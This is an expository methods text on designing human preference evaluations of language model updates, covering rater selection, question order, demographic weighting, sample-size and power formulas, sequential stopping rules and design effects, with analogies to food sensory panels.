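The order of questions affects the answers in some text tasks. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Adding questions can also change the answers. Mehr et al. (2020), in *When and Why Do Attribute Ratings Change How Consumers Evaluate An Experience?*, asked 1,499 people to imagine a disappointing stay in an Airbnb. Those who also rated details such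 as cleanliness and location gave the stay a higher overall rating, even when the only details they rated were the two worst. Few people would have guessed that the rating would rise, so a developer can't count on correcting for the effect afterwards.

Order effects seem smaller in food research. *Check-all-that-apply questions* found that it made little difference whether a list of sensory terms came before or after questions about emotions and buying. The order of terms within the list had no significant effect on how much people liked the products. But asking for the overall preference first takes no extra work, so even a small risk that earlier questions would affect it is enough reason to do so.

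Raters should also be unable to change their first answer after seeing later questions. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared speech programs in ten Indian languages, with more than 1,900 raters and 120,000 comparisons. Raters listened to two anonymous recordings and submitted an overall preference, which the software locked before showing six detailed questions on qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. The lock was meant to stop raters from revising their first reaction to fit reasons they thought of later.

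The lock doesn't stop the overall preference from influencing the detailed ratings. Anand and colleagues call these ratings an independent breakdown, but someone who has just chosen a recording may rate its details generously to justify the choice. This may partly explain why a statistical model could predict the overall preference from the detailed ratings 86% of the time. The lock is also less effective after the first pair, because each rater judged 150 sentences and by then knew which six questions were coming. A developer can avoid both problems by collecting preferences from one group of raters and detailed ratings from another.

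## Should the judges be trained raters, experts or ordinary users?

A developer can recruit one kind of person to give preferences and another to give detailed ratings. Food companies split the work this way, following Lawless's rule that trained panels describe products and consumers say what they like.

Ares and Varela's *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* explains why trained panelists shouldn't be asked how much they like a product. They have learned to set their own tastes aside, and ten or so of them can't represent a market. They have also learned to judge qualities such as bitterness and texture separately. The foam on an espresso can make the coffee seem much more bitter to a customer, but a trained panel may score two cups with different foam as equally bitter.

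Experts and consumers may even disagree about whether a quality is good or bad. Ares and Varela cite a study of olive oil in which fusty, musty and rancid flavours, which experts count as defects, made the oil more appealing to most consumers. Chatbot users may likewise enjoy flattery or a confident guess that an expert would mark down.

The other half of the rule, that consumers can't describe products, has weakened. Ares and Varela report that individual consumers use rating scales very differently, but their average ratings usually show the same differences between products as a trained panel's. Panelists' skills also transfer poorly to unfamiliar products, on which they do no better than consumers. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that raters trained on coding answers will judge medical ones well.

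### Building a trained panel

The international standard *Sensory analysis* (ISO, 2023) sets out the usual procedure for selecting and training assessors. Naive assessors meet no particular criterion. Those who pass tests of their senses become screened assessors, and those who then learn a method become trained assessors. An expert assessor has long experience of testing and gives consistent, repeatable results.

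Domain experts differ from trained raters. Ares and Varela note that professional tasters of coffee, tea and wine often work alone, without the selection and training that a panel gets. Similarly, a doctor who rates chatbot answers knows medicine but may not apply the same standard as another doctor.

Training a panel takes longer than most developers would expect. For *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces*, ten people passed taste-recognition and triangle tests, then trained for 32 hours over eight weeks. The six panelists in *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms* had completed 120 hours of training and more than 1,000 hours of testing. Some panels also have a pass mark. In *Matrix‐Dependent Sweet–Sour Psychophysics*, assessors had to keep their error below 10% when rating the same concentration.

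Each step has an equivalent for text.

| Step | Food panel | Text panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Willing people, not staff close to the product | Fluent readers who didn't work on the model |
| Screen | Recognise basic tastes, find the odd sample | Find errors planted in responses |
| Train | Agree on terms, practise with reference samples | Define each criterion, practise on responses that illustrate each score |
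| Validate | Reach a pass mark | Reach a pass mark on new pairs |
| Monitor | Retest and retrain periodically | Hide repeated pairs and pairs with a known answer in the work |

Many food laboratories skip some of these steps. *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* covered 179 panels and found that only about 12% of the papers had validated the training. About 15% used tests of liking, which under the rule are only for consumers.

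Asking people whether they are experts is no substitute for screening them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the other crowdworkers and 80.8% for students recruited locally.

A short briefing isn't enough either. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 computer science students an hour of training before they compared chatbot responses. The two students who judged each pair gave the same answer 59% of the time, compared with about 36% expected by chance. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage a range of opinions, which suits a preference test but means the students were still naive raters.

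### When experts and crowds read the same text

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries from 16 computer systems, which each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had a language model score the summaries too. On average, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

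One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random. To find out what they were responding to, Narayanan calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that a grouping accounts for. Grouping the summaries by system shows whether raters consistently scored some systems higher than others, while grouping them by article shows whether the scores depended on the article being summarized.

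| Scores from | Explained by system | Explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11–16% |
| Language model | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Chance alone | about 1% | about 6% |

The crowdworkers' scores showed no detectable difference between the systems that wrote the summaries. A developer who tested a new summariser with this panel would have seen good agreement between raters but no sign of an improvement, however large. In a preference test, both responses answer the same prompt, so raters can't favour a model because they like the story, but a panel like this one could still miss the differences between the models.

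The experts' agreement should be discounted somewhat, because they scored the summaries twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. Agreement among the crowdworkers, who worked alone, was 0.49. Narayanan therefore warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did poor work. The difference could come from the people, the procedure or both.

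Freitag and colleagues (2021), whose work Narayanan summarises, found a similar result in machine translation when they had professional translators mark the errors in translations that crowdworkers had scored. The two methods produced quite different rankings of the translation systems, and some automatic measures agreed with the translators more closely than the crowd did. The translators also used a different method from the crowd, so this study can't isolate the effect of expertise either. WMT, the competition that supplied the translations, now has professional error annotations for individual passages. Narayanan's study extends the finding to language model judges and shows that a larger judge doesn't solve the problem. As the judge grew 64-fold, its correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

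Emotional support is a less extreme case. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and crowd ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts answered 21 questions, such as how far the helper validated the other person's feelings. The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the crowd's median agreement with them was 0.33. The crowd also gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the helper replied that "we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the person's feelings, while one crowdworker thought it validated them.

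Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowdworkers doesn't close the gap with experts, based on one set of conversations rated by people with up to an hour's training. But in their figures, the trained workers fell well short on only one of the three questions, with an agreement of 0.51 compared with 0.76 among the experts. On the other two, they agreed with the experts' median rating slightly better than the experts typically agreed with each other (0.70 against 0.53, and 0.37 against 0.29).

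A narrower question can help too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues had crowdworkers look for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. With one broad question, agreement in a first trial was only 0.18. The researchers then replaced it with two questions, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. They also kept only six of eight recruits after a 50-comment qualification test. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, and a domain expert who independently labelled 120 comments matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. One expert and 120 comments are limited evidence, but they suggest that screened workers with clear questions can come close to an expert's judgment.

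### A training gain seen by two panels

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* is a rare study, in fiction, in which two panels judged the same change in training. 28 writers, mostly from leading US creative writing programmes, competed with chatbots to imitate famous authors. The chatbots first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages blind, and no writer judged their own. In the writing quality results below, an odds ratio above 1 means the judges preferred the AI.

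| Panel | Instructions only | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Both panels found an improvement, but the writers' odds ratio rose about 14-fold and the general readers' only threefold. A test with only general readers would have shown that the training helped, but not that it had removed something that put skilled writers off, part of which was cliché. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the first column covers three chatbots and the second only ChatGPT. ISO would probably also object to the writers' double role, since it advises against using assessors who are too personally involved.

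*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a companion study with 131 lay judges. When explaining their choices, the lay judges mostly praised flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives.

General readers barely agreed with each other about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 before the further training and 0.12 after it, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the writers. In a preference test, such low agreement may just mean that tastes differ, though it would be a fault in a trained panel applying a defined criterion. With 516 readers, the average preference was still clear.

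### Experts disagree too

Official olive oil tasting panels have written standards but don't always agree. According to Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain*, a 2018 study found 30% variability between panels in deciding which oils were extra virgin. The study was commissioned by Spanish bottlers and exporters, who have a commercial interest in challenging the panels.

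Experts who judge text share fewer standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. A language model given no information about the experts matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. The researchers then adjusted the model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's own written criteria to the background information made the imitation worse for seven of the nine.

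Lin and colleagues suspect that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may have been justifying their scores in hindsight. A third possibility is that the method of adjusting the model handles long descriptions badly. Whatever the reason, a developer who asks experts for a scoring guide should have them score a fresh set of responses with it and compare the results before giving the guide to anyone else.

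Experts differ, so a single expert's verdict is weak evidence for a claim about a profession. If one lawyer prefers the new model in 60 of 100 pairs, the developer has learned a good deal about that lawyer's preferences but little about those of other lawyers.

### How much do ordinary users differ?

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, created HUMAINE to see how preferences vary between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports its results from 23,404 participants in the UK and the US, who compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them in 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants chose their own topics and talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities.

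Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. A model's rank varied more with the judges' age than with their ethnicity or politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

Ranks exaggerate small differences, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the groups were similar in size, at roughly 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons each, so chance alone shouldn't make age matter twice as much as ethnicity.

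The tie rate was 10% for the overall winner and 65% for trust, ethics and safety. Participants mostly asked for information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and few of those conversations would have given them a reason to call one model safer. A developer who claims a safety gain needs prompts that test safety and raters who can recognise a failure.

Ordinary users also don't separate qualities as finely as developers might like. In a pilot study, 514 Americans rated six models on 30 qualities. Their ratings for task effectiveness and for reasoning were statistically indistinguishable, and Prolific reduced the 30 qualities to four. This fits the sensory scientists' view that consumers judge a product as a whole.

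### Weighting raters to match the users

When groups differ, the preference share depends on how many raters come from each. Post-stratification corrects for a panel with the wrong mix. The analyst calculates the share within each group and then averages the shares, weighting each group by its size in the target population:

weighted share = sum of (group's part of the population × group's preference share).

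Suppose the 1,000 stated preferences in the running example came from the following age groups, and ties were equally common in each.

| Age | Stated preferences | Prefer new model | Share | Part of the model's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 600 | 342 | 57% | 30% |
| 35–54 | 300 | 150 | 50% | 35% |
| 55 and over | 100 | 38 | 38% | 35% |
| All | 1,000 | 530 | 53% | 100% |

The weighted share is

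0.30 × 57% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.35 × 38% = 47.9%.

The new model led only because young people were over-represented on the panel. Reweighting the panel to correct for this makes a third of the result depend on 100 judgments by older people, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to 4. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 52%, which includes 50%, so the developer can't claim that users prefer the old model either. Recruiting more people over 55 would be better than giving a few of them so much weight.

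HUMAINE uses census figures as weights, which makes sense for a public ranking. A developer measuring a training gain should usually weight by the model's users instead. If 60% of them are under 35, the original 53% may be nearly right.

Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that the analyst includes. HUMAINE's model adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, but an appendix shows that the effect of some combinations differs from the sum of the separate effects. Weighting by every combination would leave too few people in each. For example, the British data have only 26 observations from Black supporters of the party Reform UK. Weighting also cannot supply the views of people who never sign up for online studies.

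### Should the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers?

On Arena and in HUMAINE, the person who writes the prompt also picks the winner. This helps because nobody else knows exactly what the writer wanted. In one dataset Kumar and colleagues used, people who had described a personal problem rated how well the reply made them feel understood, validated and so on. Crowdworkers' ratings of the same replies had a median agreement of 0.33 with theirs, and experts' ratings only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers may have come closer simply because they and the people seeking help both rate generously. But neither crowdworkers nor experts were a good substitute for the person who had asked for help.

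But people often ask a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can tell which response is easier to follow, but probably not which is correct. When people judge responses to their own prompts, it's also hard to separate the effects of the raters from those of the prompts. If older people in HUMAINE asked more about health, for example, some of the age difference could come from how the models handle health questions.

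Experts face a similar problem outside their own specialism. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with an AI judge, and they deferred to it more often on questions near their field than on questions squarely within it. That may be reasonable, but it makes their verdicts less independent. A developer who needs judgments on cardiology should therefore recruit cardiologists rather than oncologists.

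For most tests, it is best to have people write prompts from their own lives or work and judge the responses, then have other raters judge the same pairs. If the prompt writers prefer the new model and the other raters don't, the new model may be better at inferring what the writers meant. Where accuracy matters, a specialist should also check the pairs.

### Which panel for which claim?

| Claim | Raters | Question |
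|---|---|---|
| Users like the new responses more | Ordinary users, in proportions that match the model's users | Which response do you prefer? |
| The new responses are more accurate | Specialists, or raters trained to check sources, with time to do it | Which response has fewer serious errors? |
| The new responses are better on a defined quality, such as brevity | Trained raters | Which response better meets the written criterion? |
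| The new model is fit for professional use | Several people who do that job | Could you use this response at work, and what would you have to correct? |

A comparison alone can't support the last claim, because professionals may prefer the new model's response and still consider both responses unusable. They should therefore also judge each response against the standard of their own work.

Two panels are worth the expense when a change in training might please users but make the answers worse. The risk is greater if the training rewarded answers that users liked. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that had done well in tests with users, although some of its expert testers had felt something was off.

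Both panels should judge the same pairs under the same procedure. Otherwise the developer won't know whether the raters or the procedure caused a difference in results, as happened with SummEval and machine translation. The developer should also keep the two panels' results separate. Suppose ordinary users prefer the new model in 530 of 1,000 stated preferences, or 53%, and specialists prefer it in 60 of 150, or 40%. Pooling them gives 590 of 1,150, or 51.3%, which describes neither group and depends on how many specialists the developer could afford.

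The developer should instead report both 53% and 40%, and read the pairs on which the two panels disagreed. If the specialists found factual errors that users had missed, the users' approval does not justify choosing the new model. But if the specialists only disliked a chatty tone, and the model is meant for the general public, the users' preference should count for more.

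## How many judgments does it take to detect a small preference?

In the last example, 150 preferences from specialists gave a clearer result than 1,000 from ordinary users. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 90 less than 2% of the time, compared with about 6% for 530 to 470. The specialists' result was clearer because it was 10 points from an even split, while the users' was only 3, and the number of judgments needed to detect a preference rises steeply as the preference gets smaller.

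### The formula

In this section, δ is the true preference margin and n is the number of stated preferences. The observed share of preferences for one model varies from test to test around the true share, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n. The observed share is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half.

If the true share were exactly at that threshold, the test would succeed only half the time, because the observed share falls below the true one as often as above it. For 90% power, the true share must be another 1.28 standard errors further out. That gives

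δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n,

which rearranges to

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

For 80% power, 0.84 replaces 1.28 and the result is about 1.96/δ².

| True margin | Share | Preferences for 80% power | Preferences for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 5 points | 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 3 points | 53% | 2,180 | 2,920 |
| 2 points | 52% | 4,910 | 6,570 |
| 1 point | 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

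Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. The table leaves out ties, so if 20% of judgments are ties, getting 2,920 stated preferences takes 3,650 judgments. If the judgments are not independent, even more are needed.

The formula is approximate but good enough for planning. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, calculated that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes about 114 observations. The formula gives 117. Exact calculations are safer for small tests. In an example from sensR's *Sensory discrimination power analysis*, the power of a 100-trial test is 73% by the approximation and 70% by the exact calculation.

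In the running example, the new model needed 532 of the 1,000 preferences. If its true share is 53%, it will get 530 on average, so the developer had only about a 46% chance of detecting this 3-point margin. With 1,000 preferences, a test has 90% power only for margins of about 5 points or more.

Low power also makes significant results overstate the margin. If the true margin is 3 points, the tests that reach 532 will show an average margin of about 4.4 points, because only samples that overstate the margin by chance reach that number. A developer who announces only significant results will therefore tend to exaggerate the gains.

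### What 100 tasters can detect

ESN recommends 80 to 100 consumers for a paired preference test. By the formula, a test of that size has a 90% chance of detecting a preference if 66% to 68% of consumers truly prefer the better product, which is 16 to 18 points above an even split. If 53% of consumers truly preferred it, a test with 100 consumers would find a significant preference for it about 7% of the time.

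That may be adequate for a company that would launch a new recipe only if it won easily. But it is a poor basis for concluding that two recipes are equally good, because an even split may only mean that the test was too small. Even if 60% of the market prefers one recipe, a test with 100 consumers will fail to detect that preference more often than not.

Developers who copy the food industry's sample sizes or rely on conventional effect sizes will have the same problem. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested whether people preferred personalised responses from an AI assistant. Its power analysis assumed a "medium" effect, a preference of about 74%, which required 32 people. The study had 34 and observed a preference of 62%. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a true preference of 62% would take about 135 people. The study sensibly treats its result as descriptive.

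### How common are small margins?

Lee applied the formula to existing human judgments of AI output. The main data came from 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 stated preferences. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had margins of 10 points or less. The median margin among those six was 7.2 points. Detecting a margin of that size with 90% power takes about 506 preferences.

The median margin across all 34 pairs was 32 points, which takes only 26 preferences to detect. This contradicts Lee's conclusion that most comparisons have small margins and need far more judgments than developers usually collect. But most of those pairs probably matched models of quite different quality. A developer checking a training gain compares two versions of one model, which are likely to be closer.

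Lee also analysed images and code. In Pick-a-Pic, where people choose between two images generated from the same prompt, 14.2% of 5,016 comparisons had margins of 10 points or less. In BigCodeArena, where people can run the programs that two models write, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) had margins that small. Lee takes this to mean that code is hard to judge even when people can see whether it works.

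Those percentages are unreliable because some comparisons had as few as 10 preferences. With 10 preferences, a margin of 10 points or less means a split of 6 to 4 or closer. A model with a true win rate of 70% would still produce a split that close in about a third of samples, and two equal models would produce a wider split about as often. The image figures are also for single prompts, so they don't show how often two image models are close overall.

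### Can a better choice of prompts save judgments?

It seems wasteful to spend judgments on prompts that reveal the difference between two models less clearly than others do. In the earlier example, the new model's share is 62% on coding prompts, which make up 40% of the total, and 47% on the rest.

Testing only coding prompts would raise the margin from 3 points to 12 and cut the number of preferences needed from 2,920 to 182. But the result would describe only coding, so the developer wouldn't learn that users prefer the old model for everything else.

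The developer could instead collect extra judgments on coding and then weight the two groups back to 40% and 60%. This preserves the original question but loses the saving. The variance of the weighted share is about

0.25 × (0.4²/n₁ + 0.6²/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of coding and other preferences. With 1,000 preferences in total, the variance is lowest when 400 concern coding, the same proportion as in real use. Spending 800 on coding would double it, because the other 200 would have to represent 60% of the prompts.

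Lee proves more generally that when the differences between models are spread evenly across many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the judgments does substantially better in the worst case than following the prompts' natural proportions. When the differences are concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, Lee finds that it can help to first collect a few judgments on every kind, then collect the rest on the kinds with the largest margins.

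Lee tried this on real data by repeatedly sampling from existing judgments. Almost every prompt on Chatbot Arena is unique, so Lee grouped the prompts into broad categories, for example by language. The two-stage method didn't improve power on average there, and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions on which people had judged 15 pairs of models, average power rose from 6.7% to 8.1%. Most pairs showed no improvement, and the tests still had too little power to be of much use.

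Even when the method works, a significant result shows a preference only on the selected prompts, because the test uses only the second-stage judgments and doesn't reweight them to represent the full set of prompts. The new model could win that test and still have an overall share below 50%.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by weighting each judgment according to how likely the method was to select its prompt. A language model predicted which prompts would produce a clear preference. Choosing prompts this way required fewer judgments than random selection in 57% to 59% of trials across three datasets, compared with about 50% expected from a method with no advantage. Choosing prompts on which the two models' answers differed most in wording did worse than random selection. The researchers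 also ranked sets of models with 7% to 22% of the available judgments, but much of that reduction came from choosing which models to compare, which a developer with only two models cannot do.

Lee's evidence for curated benchmarks is mixed. Lee says MT-Bench produces larger margins than Chatbot Arena because preferences on it vary about 1.5 times less from prompt to prompt. But among the model pairs in Lee's main analysis, the median margin was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Arena (32.1), and a slightly larger fraction of MT-Bench pairs had margins of 10 points or less. A separate comparison with equal numbers of judgments favours MT-Bench, but the two sources contain different sets of model pairs.

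The 1.5-fold difference may also be an artefact of how many judgments each prompt received. Almost every Arena prompt has a single judgment, so a model's win rate on that prompt can only be 0% or 100%. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, and averaging them brings the win rates closer together even if its questions are just as varied.

Curated prompts can still enlarge margins if the developer picks them for the skill the training was meant to improve. Testing on such prompts is a sensible way to check whether the training worked as intended, but it can't establish what share of users will prefer the new model.

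### Why a small pilot can't set the sample size

Lee advises developers to run a pilot with 30 to 100 stated preferences and put the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, one model gets 28 of 50 preferences, which is 6 points above an even split, so the full test should need about 731 preferences.

A share based on 50 preferences has a standard error of 7 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the margin runs from about −8 to 20 points. Detecting a true margin of 20 points would take 66 preferences, while detecting a margin of 1 point would take 26,300. The pilot can't distinguish between these margins or rule out a margin of zero. If the true margin is 3 points, a test with 731 preferences has 37% power instead of the planned 90%.

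Running the full test only after a promising pilot makes this worse. Suppose the true margin is 3 points and the developer can collect at most 1,000 preferences, so the full test goes ahead only if the sample size estimated from the pilot is within that limit. With a pilot of 50, that requires at least 28 preferences for the new model, which happens about 39% of the time. Every test that goes ahead will have 731 preferences or fewer, and so at most 37% power. *Sample Size Justification*, a textbook chapter, calls this follow-up bias.

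The chapter mentions a cautious alternative called safeguard power, which uses the lower end of a 60% confidence interval instead of the estimate. For Lee's pilot, the lower end is about a tenth of a percentage point, and the full test would need millions of preferences. The calculation is correct but useless for planning, because 50 preferences are too few to estimate the margin precisely.

Pilots are more useful for other purposes. *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research* (Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues, 2026) recommends them for finding confusing instructions and estimating how much data will be unusable. In a preference test, a pilot can also estimate the tie rate. If 20% of 50 answers are ties, the standard error of that rate is about 6 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the required number of judgments by only 7% or 8%.

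### The smallest margin worth acting on

Developers can't know the true margin in advance, but they can decide which margins would matter. *Sample Size Justification* recommends planning for the smallest effect of interest, so that the test has known power to detect any effect large enough to affect the decision.

Suppose the new model costs more to run, and the developer would release it only for a margin of at least 4 points. The test then needs about 1,640 stated preferences, or 2,050 judgments if 20% are ties. A test of this size will probably miss a true margin of 2 points, but the developer wouldn't release the model for a gain that small.

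One reasonable choice for the smallest margin worth detecting is the margin the developer could get without training, by telling the old model to write longer responses.

If the developer can't afford the required number of judgments, it is better to know before the test, when they can still ask a narrower question, accept lower power and report it, or skip the test and save the money.

### Looking at the results early

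Planning for a small margin can waste judgments when the true margin is large. A test sized to detect a 3-point margin needs 2,920 preferences, but if the true margin is 8 points, about 410 would have been enough. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, point out that a fixed budget can also run out before the evidence is conclusive.

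Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are significant under the ordinary 5% rule produces too many false positives. Even when the two models are equally good, the observed share varies above and below 50%, and every check is another chance for it to cross the significance threshold by luck. According to *Sequential Analysis*, another chapter of the same textbook, five equally spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to 14.2%, and 100 checks raise it to 37.4%.

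*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between two options at random. With continual checking of the results, about 35% of the simulations produced a false positive within the first 2,500 respondents.

The developer in the running example would face a milder version of this temptation. The new model is two preferences short, so the developer might want to collect another 1,000 and test again. If the developer does this whenever the first result falls short, the false positive rate rises to about 8%.

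### Planned interim checks

Medical researchers solved this problem decades ago by setting a stricter threshold for each check. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note in which McPherson made the idea accessible to doctors. McPherson showed that ten checks at the 5% level give a false positive rate of nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%.

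Tests with a few planned checks are called group-sequential tests. Two common versions are the Pocock method, which uses the same threshold at every check, and the O'Brien–Fleming method, which starts with a very strict threshold and ends with one close to 5%. The table applies the chapter's figures to a test with 90% power to detect a 3-point margin and one check halfway through.

| Design | Threshold halfway | Threshold at the end | Maximum preferences | Average if the margin is 3 points |
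|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early check | – | 5% | 2,920 | 2,920 |
| Pocock | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3,212 | 2,270 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.3% | 4.9% | 2,930 | 2,560 |

Under the Pocock design, the developer checks after 1,606 preferences and stops if either model has at least 847 of them, or 52.7%. If the true margin is 3 points, the test stops at this check about 59% of the time. If neither model reaches 847, the test continues to 3,212 preferences, where 1,668 for either model are enough to show a preference. If the models are equally good, the Pocock design uses about 3,160 preferences on average, more than a test without an early check.

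O'Brien–Fleming is usually better for a developer who has planned the test around the smallest margin worth acting on. The early check adds almost no judgments to the number required, and the test will still end early if the true margin is much larger.

The developer can also plan to stop early if success looks unlikely. A simple rule is to abandon the test if the new model is behind at the halfway point, after 1,606 preferences. This rule will stop about half of tests if the models are equal, but less than 1% if the new model has a true margin of 3 points.

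Stopping early for success inflates the estimated margin, because a test is more likely to stop early when chance has favoured the new model. If the true margin is 3 points, the Pocock tests that stop halfway in the new model's favour will show an average margin of about 3.8 points. The developer should therefore say that the test stopped early and, where possible, report an adjusted estimate.

### Checking after every judgment

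Websites that compare two versions of a page often show the results on a live dashboard, and people stop the test whenever they like what they see. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced p-values that control the false positive rate no matter when the user stops the test.

One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on the new model before each judgment. The gambler's money grows by 6% if the rater prefers the new model and shrinks by 6% if the rater prefers the old one. When the models are equally good, the bet is fair, so the gambler's chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second gambler bets on the old model in the same way. If the developer declares a winner only when one of the gamblers reaches $40, the false positive rate is at most 2 in 40, or 5%, however often the developer checks the results.

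In the running example, the first gambler would have

1.06⁵³⁰ × 0.94⁴⁷⁰ ≈ $6.

That is some evidence for the new model, but far short of $40.

If the true margin is 3 points, the gambler will reach $40 after about 2,050 preferences on average. About 80% of tests will have reached $40 after 2,920 preferences, whereas an ordinary test of that size has 90% power. A 6% bet suits a margin of 3 points, but the gambler would slowly lose money with it if the true margin were only 1 point. Both Basu Roy Chowdhury et al. and Zhou et al. therefore adjust the bets as judgments come in.

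Zhou and colleagues' test lets a developer conclude that an update raised a model's accuracy, lowered it, or changed it by less than a tolerance set in advance. Without the third option, a test of two equal models could go on indefinitely unless the developer set a maximum sample size.

Early stopping saves the fewest judgments when the models are close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, says that close models may need almost the full set of questions. For a developer looking for a 3-point margin, a few planned checks are simpler and lose little.

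A test that may stop early also needs balanced data at every point where it could stop. If the coding prompts come first, or one country's raters start before another's, an early result will cover only part of the intended comparison. The developer should collect the judgments in small batches. Each batch should have the full mix of prompts and raters, with the new model's response shown first in half of the pairs.

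## How many prompts, raters and training runs must stand behind the judgments?

All of these sample sizes are based on the assumption that the stated preferences are independent. But ten people who judge the same prompt all react to how the two models handle that prompt, and twenty judgments by one person all reflect that person's taste. The 1,000 preferences in the running example therefore probably provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

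Luck enters at five levels:

- Training run: the same recipe, run again, would produce a slightly different model.
- Prompt: another set of prompts might have suited the old model better.
- Sampled response: either model might have drawn a better or worse answer.
- Rater: another panel would have had other tastes.
- Repeated judgment: a rater who saw the same pair next week might choose differently.

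Only a rater's momentary wavering is new with every judgment. The rest can push many judgments in the same direction at once.

### The design effect

Suppose the 1,000 preferences come from 100 prompts with ten each. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much judgments of the same prompt resemble each other. It is 0 if they agree no more than judgments of different prompts, and 1 if everyone who judges a given prompt picks the same model. With m judgments per prompt, the variance of the preference share grows by a factor of

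design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the 1,000 preferences give as much information as about 526 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval widens from 49.9–56.1% to 48.7–57.3%, and the test statistic falls from 1.90 to 1.38.

A ρ of 0.1 means that the new model's true share varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The share would lie between 37% and 69% on roughly two thirds of prompts, which is not an extreme spread. In the earlier example, the difference between a 62% share on coding and 47% on everything else gives a ρ of about 0.02 by itself. Prompts can also resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to prompts that testers write from shared templates, where 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4.

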